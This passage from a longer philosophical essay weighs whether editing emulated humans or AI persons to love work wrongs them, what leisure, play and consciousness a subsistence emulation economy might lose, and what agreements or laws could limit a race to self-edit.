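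The copy has a weaker claim to have chosen her love of work if the lawyer left her own mind unchanged and signed a form letting the firm edit only her copies. The copy remembers agreeing, but the person who agreed expected to keep her evenings. The lawyer might have been more careful if she had thought of the copy's future as her own. If the firm edits a saved file of the lawyer's mind without asking anyone, the copy has no memory of agreeing to the edit.

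### Nobody there to wrong

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that are persons, as intelligent as we are, and that want to do our chores. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Slavery means forcing someone to work against her will.
2. A robot designed from the start to love laundry does laundry willingly.
3. Its designers overrule nobody's wishes, because the robot had none before they made it.
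4. Its life can be good, since it is glad to be alive and looks forward to its work.
5. Adding a contented life to the world does not make the world worse, even if that life contains no poetry or philosophy.

Petersen supports the last premise by pointing out that otherwise the world would get a little worse whenever a dolphin was born. He also compares the robot to a retriever. People bred retrievers to enjoy fetching, but nobody wrongs a retriever by throwing it a stick. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he goes further, arguing that designing robots to serve humans sexually may be very good for the robots.

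Petersen concedes that the fifth premise leads towards what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This holds that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. An economy that filled its computers with contented workers on subsistence wages might have a population much like the enormous one, though Hanson would say that the workers' lives were much better than barely worth living.

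A critic can also argue that someone with a good life may still have been wronged. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. He may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also cites a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child would rather be a slave than not exist. Petersen could answer that the child, unlike the laundry robot, will want to be free, so the second example is a weaker objection to his view than it first appears.

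Premise 3 is the difficult one for copied humans. Petersen says it is plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires against her will. A firm that edited a saved file without permission would have a poor excuse if it argued that the file isn't running and so nobody is there to object. The file already contains decades of memories and a love of painting, and if the firm started it unedited, the woman who woke up could refuse. Editing the file before starting it is like sedating somebody before brainwashing her, which is still brainwashing and not designing a person from scratch.

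A better reply for the firm is that it would never have paid to run an unedited copy. In that case, the edit adds a contented life and takes nothing from the original lawyer, who carries on as before. But the firm has still made that life by overruling the wishes in the file. Petersen's argument doesn't cover this case, because his robots have no earlier wishes. If the lawyer agreed to the edit, Petersen's objection to changing existing people doesn't apply, since he objects only to changes against their will.

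He also limits what employers may do afterwards. He holds that nobody may own a person, and that forcing a robot to do laundry after it has reasoned its way out of wanting to would be slavery. These rules would protect a copy who stopped liking contracts, but a firm could obey them and start another copy from the file.

### Emma, and the people who test the edit

Bradley and Saad's arguments in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggest that Petersen's defence would not cover the kind of emulation they describe. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts out incoherent, and the company spends millions of subjective years altering her, testing her and erasing her memories until she is useful and safe enough to sell in large numbers. It finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes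 she has just come back from a nice vacation.

The company could try to make all this acceptable by making sure Emma is happy to work for nothing. Bradley and Saad reply that it can't create her with those values. It has to cultivate them by altering a mind that already exists, which Petersen's robot designers don't do. Emma's consent doesn't help, because she could not have consented in advance to the process that made her willing to consent. Her agreement at one stage also doesn't show that she would still agree after her psychology has changed.

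A human volunteer largely avoids this problem, because the lawyer could think about the edit before anyone altered her brain. This answers the objection well for copies made from her file, but not for the copies on which experimenters first try out edits. If Shulman is right, many of those would end up impaired or mentally ill. They remember volunteering too, but nobody could have told them what an untested edit would do.

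The happiness of later copies would not make up for their suffering. Bradley and Saad consider whether the company could compensate Emma with large amounts of pleasure. They answer that pleasure doesn't generally erase a wrong, and certainly can't when someone else receives it. A thief who robs one person doesn't undo the robbery by giving someone else a generous present.

They also doubt that paying Emma would prevent exploitation, because she would have had no real opportunity to look for other work and the company would have shaped her attitude to the work she does. The second objection applies less to a copy of the lawyer, who remembers asking for the change. But if the firm controls the computer she runs on, she may have no more opportunity than Emma to look for other work.

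### Choosing a career for someone else

Chomanski raised a different objection in 2019 that doesn't require a victim. He grants that a willing servant might be autonomous on some accounts, and that building such servants might do more good than harm. He objects instead to the builders' attitude. They arrange another person's desires so that she has only one realistic career option, and disregard her ability to reason about what to do with her life. He considers this manipulativeness, which he treats as a vice in Aristotle's sense.

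A defender of willing servants can answer that a builder's bad character gives the servant no grounds for complaint. It is also hard to distinguish steering from ordinary upbringing. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative to build a mind with an 80% chance of choosing service, but admits any exact threshold may be arbitrary.

His objection clearly applies to an employer who edits a lawyer's file so that she will never want another career, but not to a lawyer who edits only herself, for her own reasons. If she edits herself in order to sell copies, though, she is choosing the copies' careers for them, and each copy will remember being the person who manipulated it.

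Chomanski (2023) argues in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* that the practice should not generally be a crime, though he thinks it may be wrong. He compares it with a professor who talks a trusting student into an academic career by hiding how happy other graduates are in business or law. The professor acts badly, but a neighbour who locked him up for it would be going too far, and Chomanski thinks criminal punishment would be excessive for the same reason.

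In another version of the story, the professor slips a mind-control pill into the student's water. Chomanski thinks a violent response may be justified in that case, because the pill overrides abilities and values she already had. A newly built mind has no existing abilities or values to override, so he thinks its makers are more like a professor who shapes the interests of a first-year student with no career plans.

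For emulations, the pill example matters more than the conclusion about robots. A firm that secretly edits a lawyer's file does what the professor does with the pill, so Chomanski's argument doesn't excuse it. A lawyer who reads the form and agrees to the edit is more like a student who knowingly takes the pill. But her copies are made after the edit, so they never chose it.

The comparison with a neighbour may also count against laws that most people accept. Few people think hygiene laws are outrageous, even though it would be outrageous for a neighbour to lock up a restaurant owner for having a dirty kitchen. The professor example also differs in scale, since the professor misleads one student and a firm could run a million copies of one edited file. Chomanski allows a possible exception for extreme servility, such as a robot butler who would gladly die to spare its owner a 1% risk of death.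 He doubts that any law could set the right threshold and would let different communities set their own.

### Borrowed desires

Bales argues that the makers wrong the servants themselves by impairing their autonomy. He imagines AIs that are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral, but whose desires all relate to serving. Such an AI vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. He thinks an agent hardly governs itself if its every desire depends on someone else's.

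This part of his argument mostly doesn't apply to the lawyer. She loves contracts rather than clients, and might happily fix a badly drafted clause that nobody had asked her to read. She also still has the friends and opinions she had before the edit. The argument would apply to a worker whose owner had edited them to want whatever the owner wanted, which is closer to what Caplan expects.

Bales's other concern is where the desires came from. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann is naturally industrious. Beth isn't, until the dean hypnotises her to make her like Ann. They then have much the same psychology, but only Beth's autonomy seems badly impaired. A copy is in Beth's position if a firm edited its file without permission. If Beth had asked to be hypnotised, it would be much less clear that her autonomy was impaired. The lawyer is in that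 position, and so are her copies, subject to the reservations about savings and wages.

The depth of the edit also matters. On Mele's account, as Bales reads it, designers compel a mind if they give it desires that it is practically unable to shed. Humans may have a few of these, such as the desire for food, but they can revise many others. An edit that left the lawyer able to tire of contracts would therefore impair her autonomy less than one that didn't. But an employer who needs years of continuous memory would pay more for the edit that left her unable to tire of them.

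Someone can resist the whole argument by denying that autonomy depends on a person's history or on her relations with others. Bales assumes both and says both are controversial. He acknowledges that autonomy might matter less to artificial minds than to us, but this doubt has little force for a copied human, because she was one of us until she was scanned.

### Klara and Cam

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is an "Artificial Friend" devoted to a girl named Josie. She ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that nobody should build a mind like hers, because she can't appreciate that she matters as much as Josie does.

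His argument is about AI designed never to act against human interests and always to share human goals. Such an AI can't reject its makers' values or rebel against its makers. He thinks any mind with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both, so nobody should design such a mind to be safe and aligned in this sense. He defends the importance of self-respect partly by analogy. Everyone agrees that we should recognise other people's worth, and it would be odd if each of us could ignore only our own.

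Schwitzgebel doesn't object to humble work or to enjoying it. He describes Cam, a sixty-year-old custodian who has cleaned a university cafeteria since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam likes the job, stops professors for short intellectual conversations, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot that chose such a life for similar reasons would quit if its conditions became bad enough, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think it would lack self-respect.

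An edited lawyer could be like Cam, if she loves contracts but would fight a firm that cheated her, or like Klara, if she accepts low pay because she thinks her time matters less than her client's. If wages were near subsistence, an observer might be unable to tell which she was, because a copy of Cam with no savings couldn't afford to quit either.

In earlier work with Mara Garza, Schwitzgebel argued that AI persons should have a long time to explore their values before committing themselves to service or sacrifice. A copied human has an advantage over a robot here, because she inherits a childhood, an adolescence and years of adult life in which she could have rejected the law. But the edit may have ended that exploration, and a copy that runs for one day has no time to resume it.

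Utilitarians can reply to Schwitzgebel that a world of delighted servants contains a great deal of pleasure and very little suffering. He accepts that he and they will probably have to disagree. For everyone else, he describes parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at nine to save money. This example is stronger evidence about short-lived copies, whose makers plan their end before starting them, than about Klara, whom nobody kills. However, Hanson doesn't expect emulations to see that end as death.

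### Workers nobody designed

A market could also fill with copies of people who already loved work, without anyone having designed their motives. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen uses a similar case to defend design. He supposes that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, gives humans a much stronger desire to do science or art. It would be strange to call those people less free than we are. But a machine that made people to order could build an exact duplicate of one of them today. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the evolved person would be free and the duplicate wouldn't, just because they came to exist in different ways.

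Bales prefers an account on which an influence on a person's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her agency, and only an agent can show that. If AIs came to want to serve us through some cosmic accident, this objection would not apply to them. Neither would Chomanski's, because there would be no manipulative builder. Schwitzgebel's would still partly apply, because he considers a lack of self-respect a flaw whether it is innate or learned, though there might be nobody to blame for it.

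Copying workaholics is not much like a cosmic accident, however, because a gene can spread without anybody wanting the result, while someone has to pay for each copy of a lawyer. An investor might look through a thousand files and choose to run one lawyer because she never asks for an evening off. He did not give her that trait, but he brought her into existence because of it. Dog breeders do something similar when they breed the retrievers that most enjoy fetching, and Petersen counts that as design. A client who hires the cheapest good lawyer without thinking about her motives is much less like a breeder.

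The philosopher Pruss (2026) would condemn the investor in any case. He argues on Kantian grounds that making an artificial person for any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if our purpose is for them to live their own free life. Applied to emulations, this would rule out copying a lawyer to meet demand, edited or not, and so most of the economy Hanson describes. This argument also seems to count against parents who have a second child to keep the first one company. Pruss also argues, more narrowly, that designers control a digital person by deciding its basic purposes in life. That objection applies to the edit but not to copying a natural workaholic, whose purposes nobody designed.

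Such a copy could still complain about her pay or what happens to her in the evening. But if she respects herself and is glad to exist, most arguments against willing servants give her no reason to complain about her love of work.

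## What would be lost with leisure, play and consciousness

A copied workaholic might not object to how she came to love work, but her life could still lack something that makes other lives good. Bostrom fears that competition could remove leisure and play, and might eventually remove consciousness as well. Workers could lose leisure and play without losing consciousness, since a lawyer who works 18 hours a day can be fully conscious and enjoy every hour. An economy of unconscious machines would have nobody in it to experience either work or leisure.

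### Time off and games

In one sense, leisure is time away from paid work. The lawyer who works 18 hours a day, sleeps for four and rests for two has very little of it. The ancient Greeks thought of leisure instead as time devoted to activities worth doing for their own sake. If the lawyer loves contracts so much that she would draft them unpaid, she might seem to have leisure all day.

But she can't spend a week on one clause because it interests her, or put the file away when she loses interest. Her clients pay for finished contracts, and at a subsistence wage she has to keep finishing them. However much she enjoys the work, she has lost the freedom to spend time on something that doesn't pay.

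Play needs some of the same freedom. The philosopher Bernard Suits held that a person plays when she temporarily diverts resources from practical purposes to activities she does for their own sake (quoted in Eichberg, *Do we need a definition of games?*). A worker who must sell every waking hour to pay for her hardware has nothing to divert. Some play might survive because it made her better at her job. But if a game of chess improved her afternoon's drafting, her firm would have no reason to care whether she played it for fun.

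Games are a narrower category. *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (Hurka, 2019) explains Suits's three-part account of them. A game has a goal that people can understand without knowing the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The players accept the rules because they want the challenge, which is why a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. Suits summarizes a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he observes that people consider it irrational to add such obstacles to anything except a game.

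A competitive market also makes it expensive to turn work into play. Suppose the lawyer drafts a contract in two hours, finishes nine in an 18-hour day and earns just enough to cover her $48 of hardware. To make the job more fun, she starts drafting from memory, without looking anything up. Each contract now takes three hours, so she finishes six and is $16 short.

She could still have much of what makes games worthwhile. Hurka thinks success in a game is valuable, apart from the fun, because reaching a difficult goal through skill and effort is an achievement. Work can offer achievement too, and its results can matter in their own right, as a cure for a disease does. For a lawyer, rescuing a merger that everyone thought was dead is an achievement, but routine work such as finding missing signatures probably isn't. So the harder her work is, the less she loses by giving up games.

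Suits's own argument for games assumes the opposite of a subsistence economy, a utopia where people can have anything they want by snapping their fingers. He argues that they would eventually go back to building houses by hand because it takes skill. Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, doubts that sport would stay interesting in such a world. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much he would lift after a year. Copying could cause this problem much earlier. A lawyer who thought of taking up the piano might be able to look up how well 500 copies of her played after a year of lessons. But two fresh copies would be perfectly matched at chess.

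Eichberg objects that Suits modelled his definition on modern competitive sport. The definition excludes Ring a Ring o' Roses, which Suits regarded as a kind of dance. Much ordinary playfulness has no goal or rules. If every minute has to earn back what it costs, the lawyer would lose humming and teasing her friends as well as golf.

### Three verdicts on a contented lawyer

Whether a digital worker's life lacks anything depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory. Hedonists think only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted.

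A lawyer who has been edited very thoroughly might work 18 hours a day, enjoy it, want nothing else and have no close friends. For a fair test, we can assume that her contentment is real and lasting.

A hedonist would probably think the edited worker is doing very well. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Suppose she enjoys each of her 20 waking hours at a level of 3, for a total of 60 a day. Before the edit, she worked for 12 hours at a level of 1 and had four free hours at a level of 5, for a total of 32. On these invented figures, the edit nearly doubled her well-being, even though she lost her evenings.

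The usual objection is that pleasure can't be all that matters. In the encyclopedia's example, a person chooses between a fulfilling human life of 80 years and the life of an oyster, which feels faint pleasure and lasts as long as the person likes. If Bentham was right, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough, but many people would never choose it. The example is less fanciful for digital workers, because someone could keep a mind running for a million years while it faintly enjoys checking signatures.

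John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking some pleasures above others in quality, as judged by people who have experienced both. The lawyer remembers painting and now enjoys contracts, so she meets his condition. But the edit changed which she prefers, so her ranking is poor evidence of their quality.

Hedonism also implies, oddly, that her life would be no worse if her firm secretly gave her dummy contracts that nobody would ever sign, as long as she enjoyed them just as much. This is a version of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people any experiences they like while they lie plugged in. Hedonists can reply that people may keep believing that real accomplishments matter because the belief brings them more pleasure, whether or not it is true.

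The simplest desire theory implies that the lawyer's life could hardly be better, since she wants to draft contracts and does so all day. But it also implies that anyone could improve a life by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but leaves the user with a very strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking it daily would satisfy many desires, but hardly anyone thinks it would make life better. An edit that made the lawyer crave drafting contracts without enjoying it would be much like this drug.

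A desire theorist can give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or count only the desires they would have if they were fully informed. The lawyer's desire to work may meet both standards, because she remembers what evenings with friends were like and still wants only to work on contracts. If so, she resembles the brilliant mathematician in a well-known example, who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for the mathematician. For those who don't, the example is the main objection to desire theories.

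On an objective-list theory, the lawyer's life is worse for lacking friendship, and for lacking play if play is on the list. Her life could still be good overall, since she may have knowledge and achievement. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. The lawyer might reasonably ask why playing a game that bored her would do her any good.

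Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which friendship and play benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. On this view, the charades would do the lawyer no good today, but the edit still harmed her because it took away her capacity to benefit from play. This seems the most plausible account of what she has lost, since it explains the harm even if she is right that more free time would not help her as she is now.

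These theories apply to one life at a time, and some of the loss may not show up in any single life. One contented workaholic among painters and parents does not reduce the world's variety, but a world containing only a trillion copies of her would have far less of it. In a footnote to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that a world of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable on other moral grounds, though he adds that moral theories differ on which grounds.

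### The Mindless Outsourcers

The loss of consciousness would be harder to excuse, because all three theories are about what is good for somebody. In Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers", the loss happens through a series of sensible business decisions.

The scenario starts with people who upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate modules for single abilities, such as arithmetic, in an uploaded brain and connect them to modules from other people's brains. A module that follows a common standard can work with more partners, so it earns more, and other designs become rare. Several standards might coexist, with some modules specialising in translating between them.

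The lawyer first rents arithmetic from a firm Bostrom names Arithmetic-Modules Inc., because it is cheaper than doing her own accounts. Later she rents a language module that expresses her thoughts better than she can, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and manages her affairs. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

Eventually, the economy might contain single modules, vast colonies of them, and systems as complex as a human brain but organised differently. If none of them is conscious, Bostrom calls the result an "uninhabited society". He thinks a conscious machine can matter as much as a conscious human, so he doesn't object to replacing neurons with silicon. But he doesn't think complexity alone makes a system matter. People close down multinational corporations, which are very complex, without thinking they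 have harmed the corporations themselves.

If only the workers were unconscious, conscious owners could still live on the profits. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes how the owners and customers might disappear too. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Then banks run by algorithms replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories instead of into family cars. The economy could keep growing and even colonise other planets, but nobody would benefit. Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and takes the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land.

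### What would have to be true

Outsourcing would end this way only if abilities are separable, so that arithmetic, for example, still works when removed from the rest of a brain. Renting a module must also be more efficient than doing the work oneself, even after counting the time it takes to explain the task. Suppose the lawyer needs ten minutes to check some figures. A module that does it in one minute saves her time if she can brief it in five minutes, but not if the briefing takes twelve.

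Economists have long asked a similar question about companies. Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) argued that firms exist partly because buying every task separately on a market is costly. Bostrom mentions this literature as background and accepts that something similar may be true of minds. A mathematics module might need to fit one particular language module, and both might need to fit the executive module. Modules would then be hard to standardise, and the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind.

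He sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be efficient only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a skill into another head or send large amounts of data to another brain. Copying also favours modules because a million copies of the lawyer can share the cost of developing the same connection to the arithmetic module, so even an expensive connection may be worth building.

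The scenario also requires that the efficient arrangement not be conscious. This is its least certain part, because nobody knows what consciousness depends on. If any system that can plan, remember and combine information as a lawyer does is conscious, then a colony of modules that does her job will be conscious too. Outsourcing would then change who is conscious, but the economy would still contain conscious beings. If consciousness instead depends on some feature of human brains that a more efficient design can do without, competition would tend to remove that feature, and consciousness with it.

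The change could also be hard to notice. If the lawyer has rented a language module to express her thoughts, the module might keep describing her rich inner life after she no longer had one.

Spiegelman's monster, the RNA that *Technology will destroy human nature* uses as its comparison, illustrates how far such a loss could go. Over 74 generations of copying in a dish, the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220, an average loss of about 4% per generation, because shorter strands copied faster. If the lawyer handed over 4% of her remaining thinking at each upgrade, she would be doing less than 5% of it herself after 74 upgrades. However, the RNA could lose so much because the biologist Sol Spiegelman supplied everything it needed. A worker has to earn her living in a complicated world, so she can hand over an ability only if something else will do the job.

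Hanson gives reasons to think human-like minds would last for some time. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and would keep most of those desires even when they no longer served a purpose. Spaghetti code is software so tangled that nobody can safely remove a part. If Hanson is also right that evolved habits are better repaired than discarded, removing them might bring no advantage.

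This is a good argument about the early years of emulation, when engineers can make only small changes, and Hanson offers no assurances about the long term. It is much weaker for machines that were never based on human brains. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers unconscious workers most likely among AI systems built from scratch, though he thinks repeated modification might also make emulations less human. AI built from scratch already does a great deal of skilled work, so an economy could come to be run by unconscious workers without anyone outsourcing parts of their own thinking.

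### Could play survive as display?

Play might survive as a display of fitness that uses up resources, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom considers whether consciousness could survive in the same way and gives three reasons for doubt.

The first reason, that uploads don't need to attract mates, is weaker than it looks, because the lawyer still needs an investor to agree to pay for her next copy. She might charm him as she would have charmed a suitor.

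Bostrom's second reason, that an auditor could inspect her mind directly, largely addresses that possibility. A signal has to be hard to fake, but it can be easy for an honest person to send. A fit peacock still has to grow its tail, whereas an honest lawyer could pay for a single inspection, and the certificate would cover every copy made from the same file. If nobody understood her brain well enough to inspect it, the investor could start a test copy and see how well it drafted. Either method would be faster and more reliable than judging her by an evening of jokes.

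Display might still be useful where tests don't work well. A client may want to know whether the lawyer will stay loyal for ten years, which a test copy can't show in a few days. But a clan with thousands of members would have a long record of behavior that the client could consult.

The third reason is that many displays have no value in themselves. Bostrom writes that future minds might have displays like the nightingale's song, or ones more like the toad's croak.

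Even attractive displays might lose the experience that makes them good. A lawyer who entertains clients over dinner doesn't have to find anything funny. Competition would preserve her amusement only if she told worse jokes without it. Humans may need to be amused to joke well, but an edited mind or a rented joke module might do just as well without amusement. Consciousness would survive as a display only if unconscious minds couldn't imitate it cheaply and clients cared about the difference.

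### Alexander and Hanson on the value of a working life

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander places emulations on a spectrum between present-day people and the Ascended Economy. They range from workers with leisure, to workers without it, to workers whose stimulant and reward edits keep them from thinking about anything except the task. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of this last kind of worker and one with no people at all. These workers might be conscious, but "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". At best, he says, their world would be a weak version of a universe converted into pure pleasure, if employers used the reward edits generously.

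In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander takes the side of foragers, who valued leisure over work. He thinks Alexander sees value in people only when they are having sex, relaxing or letting their minds wander. Yet the people we respect and celebrate today tend to be workaholics, so Hanson can't believe most of us would find no value in emulations like them.

Hanson is right that a life devoted to work can be valuable, but he overstates Alexander's position. Alexander was describing minds that could never think about anything else, and the workaholics people admire are not like that. A great scientist may work 80 hours a week, but she also wonders whether she is asking the right question, argues with rivals and worries about what her discovery will be used for. Hanson also replies that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early years. That is a prediction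 about which minds would exist, so it doesn't answer Alexander's charge against thoughtless workers if they did exist.

Admiration is also an uncertain guide to how good a life is for the person living it. We may admire a doctor who ruined her health fighting an epidemic without thinking that doing so was good for her. We usually admire workaholics for achieving something difficult or important, and the millionth copy of a digital worker checking a lease may not be doing that.

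Alexander's charge has a weakness too, since an experience can be worth having without being interesting. In a passage that Alexander himself later quoted, Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. If so, repetition need not spoil a contract that the lawyer truly enjoys. Her life might be narrow but still much better than nothing, which would make her world very different from one with no people in it.

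A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias took Hanson to mean that a workaholic's life is worth at least half as much as an ordinary one. If the value of lives can be added up, two such lives would make up for the loss of one ordinary life, and Hanson expects enormous numbers of emulations. Another reader replied that lives barely worth living would not make the change glorious, and that the emulations' lives should be "awesomely fun". Both positions depend on the workers being conscious.

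### Whose values should decide?

Hanson advises people to study this future from the point of view of those who would live in it before disowning it. In the book passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wants readers to find out what emulations enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of us.

Alexander accepts that our ancestors would be horrified by us, and that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are happy working 18 hours a day. But he points out that the society in *Brave New World* also has little crime, plenty of food and full employment. He concedes that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but says he may defend them anyway because they are his.

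He is also irritated by people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value. He thinks they imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. As a test, he recalls a science-fiction story set in a pleasant future where rape was legal and people regarded anyone who objected as a bigot. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. If some future values would be unacceptable, they don't become acceptable just because our descendants hold them.

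Alexander's answer doesn't settle the dispute, because the edited lawyer could say the same about her love of contracts. He has shown that people may defend leisure without proving that it is objectively good, but not that their view should prevail. Hanson's request is more useful for finding out what they are defending. Somebody who values evenings off for the pleasure and friendship they bring might withdraw the objection on learning that the workers have plenty of both, but somebody who values play for its own sake would not.

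Listening to the workers has limits, since an edit could make them content and also make them look down on our contentment. But an edited lawyer might still make a criticism we could check ourselves, such as that many people spend their evenings on things they hardly enjoy. Hanson's method doesn't work at all for the Mindless Outsourcers, because an economy without conscious minds has no point of view to take.

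## What agreements or laws could limit the race

A lawyer who values her evenings may still work through them because her rivals do. If they value their evenings too, they might all welcome a rule against evening work. The economist Thomas Schelling described this pattern in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Professional ice hockey players knew that helmets could prevent serious head injuries, but most played bareheaded because the other players did. One player told a reporter that this was foolish and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets.

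### Long hours at law firms

The economist George Akerlof modelled the rat race in 1976. In his model, employers run assembly lines at different speeds and can't see how able each worker is. The workers on a line share what it produces, so an able worker joins a faster line than she would like, to avoid sharing with less able colleagues. Most people end up working faster than they would if employers could see their ability.

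*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work hard. They can't observe that inclination, so they look at how many hours an associate has billed. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) explains that retiring partners in this model also sell their shares to the next generation, and get more for them if their successors are productive. Associates therefore work longer than is efficient, while partners work too little because they share whatever an extra hour brings in. Data that Landers and colleagues collected from two large firms supported their account.

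Other surveys suggest many associates would like shorter hours. In an unscientific survey for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 respondents said they would accept lower pay for a lower billing requirement. In a later survey of over 500 young associates, more than half said much the same, according to WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that partners seem happier with their hours.

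A Los Angeles lawyer whose firm required 2,000 billed hours a year told the ABA Journal that lowering the requirement for everyone would not work, and that firms should consider offering a choice of hours. If Landers and colleagues are right, a choice would help very little, because an associate who took the shorter schedule would reveal that she was not the kind of person the partners wanted to promote.

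Barlevy and Neal have a rival explanation. They think associates don't yet know whether they would make good partners, and that heavy workloads help everyone find out. They cite evidence that lawyers who leave the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. If they are right, long hours produce useful information, and a cap on hours would lose some of it.

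The chance to earn more can also lengthen hours when workers have nothing to reveal, whether or not they have to compete for the money. In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) paid students $25 to test a computer program for at least 10 minutes and asked them to stay for up to 40. Only 7% stayed for the full time. When the most productive worker in each group of four could win a further $30, 55% did. Paying each student for her own output had about the same effect.

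Hidden information should matter less among digital workers, because an investor who wants to know how hard a lawyer works can test a copy. Digital workers would compete mostly on price. An edited lawyer who can live on $2.67 an hour can undercut one who needs $4, even if everybody knows exactly how good both are.

### Two lawyers and one edit

Suppose Dana and Iris are emulated lawyers competing for the same clients. Each can edit herself to work 18 hours a day and enjoy it. The table scores the outcomes by the values they hold before editing, with Dana's score first.

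| | Iris refuses | Iris edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dana edits | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Iris refuses, Dana gets 4 points by editing herself and 3 by refusing. If Iris edits herself, Dana gets 2 points by editing and 1 by refusing. Dana therefore does better by editing whatever Iris does, and the same is true of Iris. Both edit and get 2 points each, when they would have had 3 each if both had refused. They would not keep a promise to refuse, because each would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 point for editing would make refusing the better choice for both, and each would gladly accept the penalty if it also applied to the other.

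If Dana and Iris raced by working 18 hours a day without editing themselves, the game could look the same, but they would still score the result at 2. They would be tired and miss their friends, and they could vote for a limit next year or in ten years.

After the edit, workers may score the last outcome at 5, because they love the work and have plenty of it. Going back to their old lives might seem worth only 2. The agreement that would once have made them better off would then look like a loss of 3 points, so the people it was meant to protect would sincerely oppose it.

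The score of 5 does not prove that they never needed protecting, since the edit itself may have produced their approval.

### Agreeing in time

Workers who want a limit therefore have to adopt it before many of them have had the edit. If 5% of a profession's remaining unedited workers take the edit each week, unedited workers lose their majority in 14 weeks without any copying, and sooner with it. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* proposed giving each clan a single vote. This would stop edited clans from winning elections by multiplying, though they could still win by converting others.

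When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it exempted players who had already turned professional, and the last player without a helmet retired in 1997. A similar exemption for workers who already had the edit would be dangerous, because they would never have to retire and their copies could fill every job. The law would have to exempt existing workers but not new copies of them.

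Bostrom suggests that individuals could protect themselves with what he calls a safety pact. Before an edit, Dana would authorise somebody she trusted, perhaps an unedited copy of herself, to reverse it if it changed her in ways she would not have approved of beforehand. This would help if the edit was more drastic than she expected. It would not stop the race, because the copy would know that Iris had edited and that 2 is better than 1.

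Acting early also has a disadvantage, because nobody would yet know which edits were harmful. A one-year ban that voters could renew would address this fairly well. Voters would still have their original motives when deciding whether to renew it, whereas after a year of unrestricted editing, few might be able to reconsider.

### Six ways to limit the race

The instruments differ in what they act on and in how easily employers could get round them.

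| Instrument | What it targets | Main cost | A way round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on certain edits | Changes to motives | Loses useful edits and overrides people who want them | Copy people who already love work |
| Cap on working hours | The extra hours an edit allows | More expensive labour | Pause workers, speed them up or replace them daily |
| Minimum pay | Wages that unedited workers can't live on | Fewer jobs and fewer copies | Charge workers inflated rent for hardware |
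| Limit on copying | The growing supply of workers | Fewer lives | Run the permitted copies faster |
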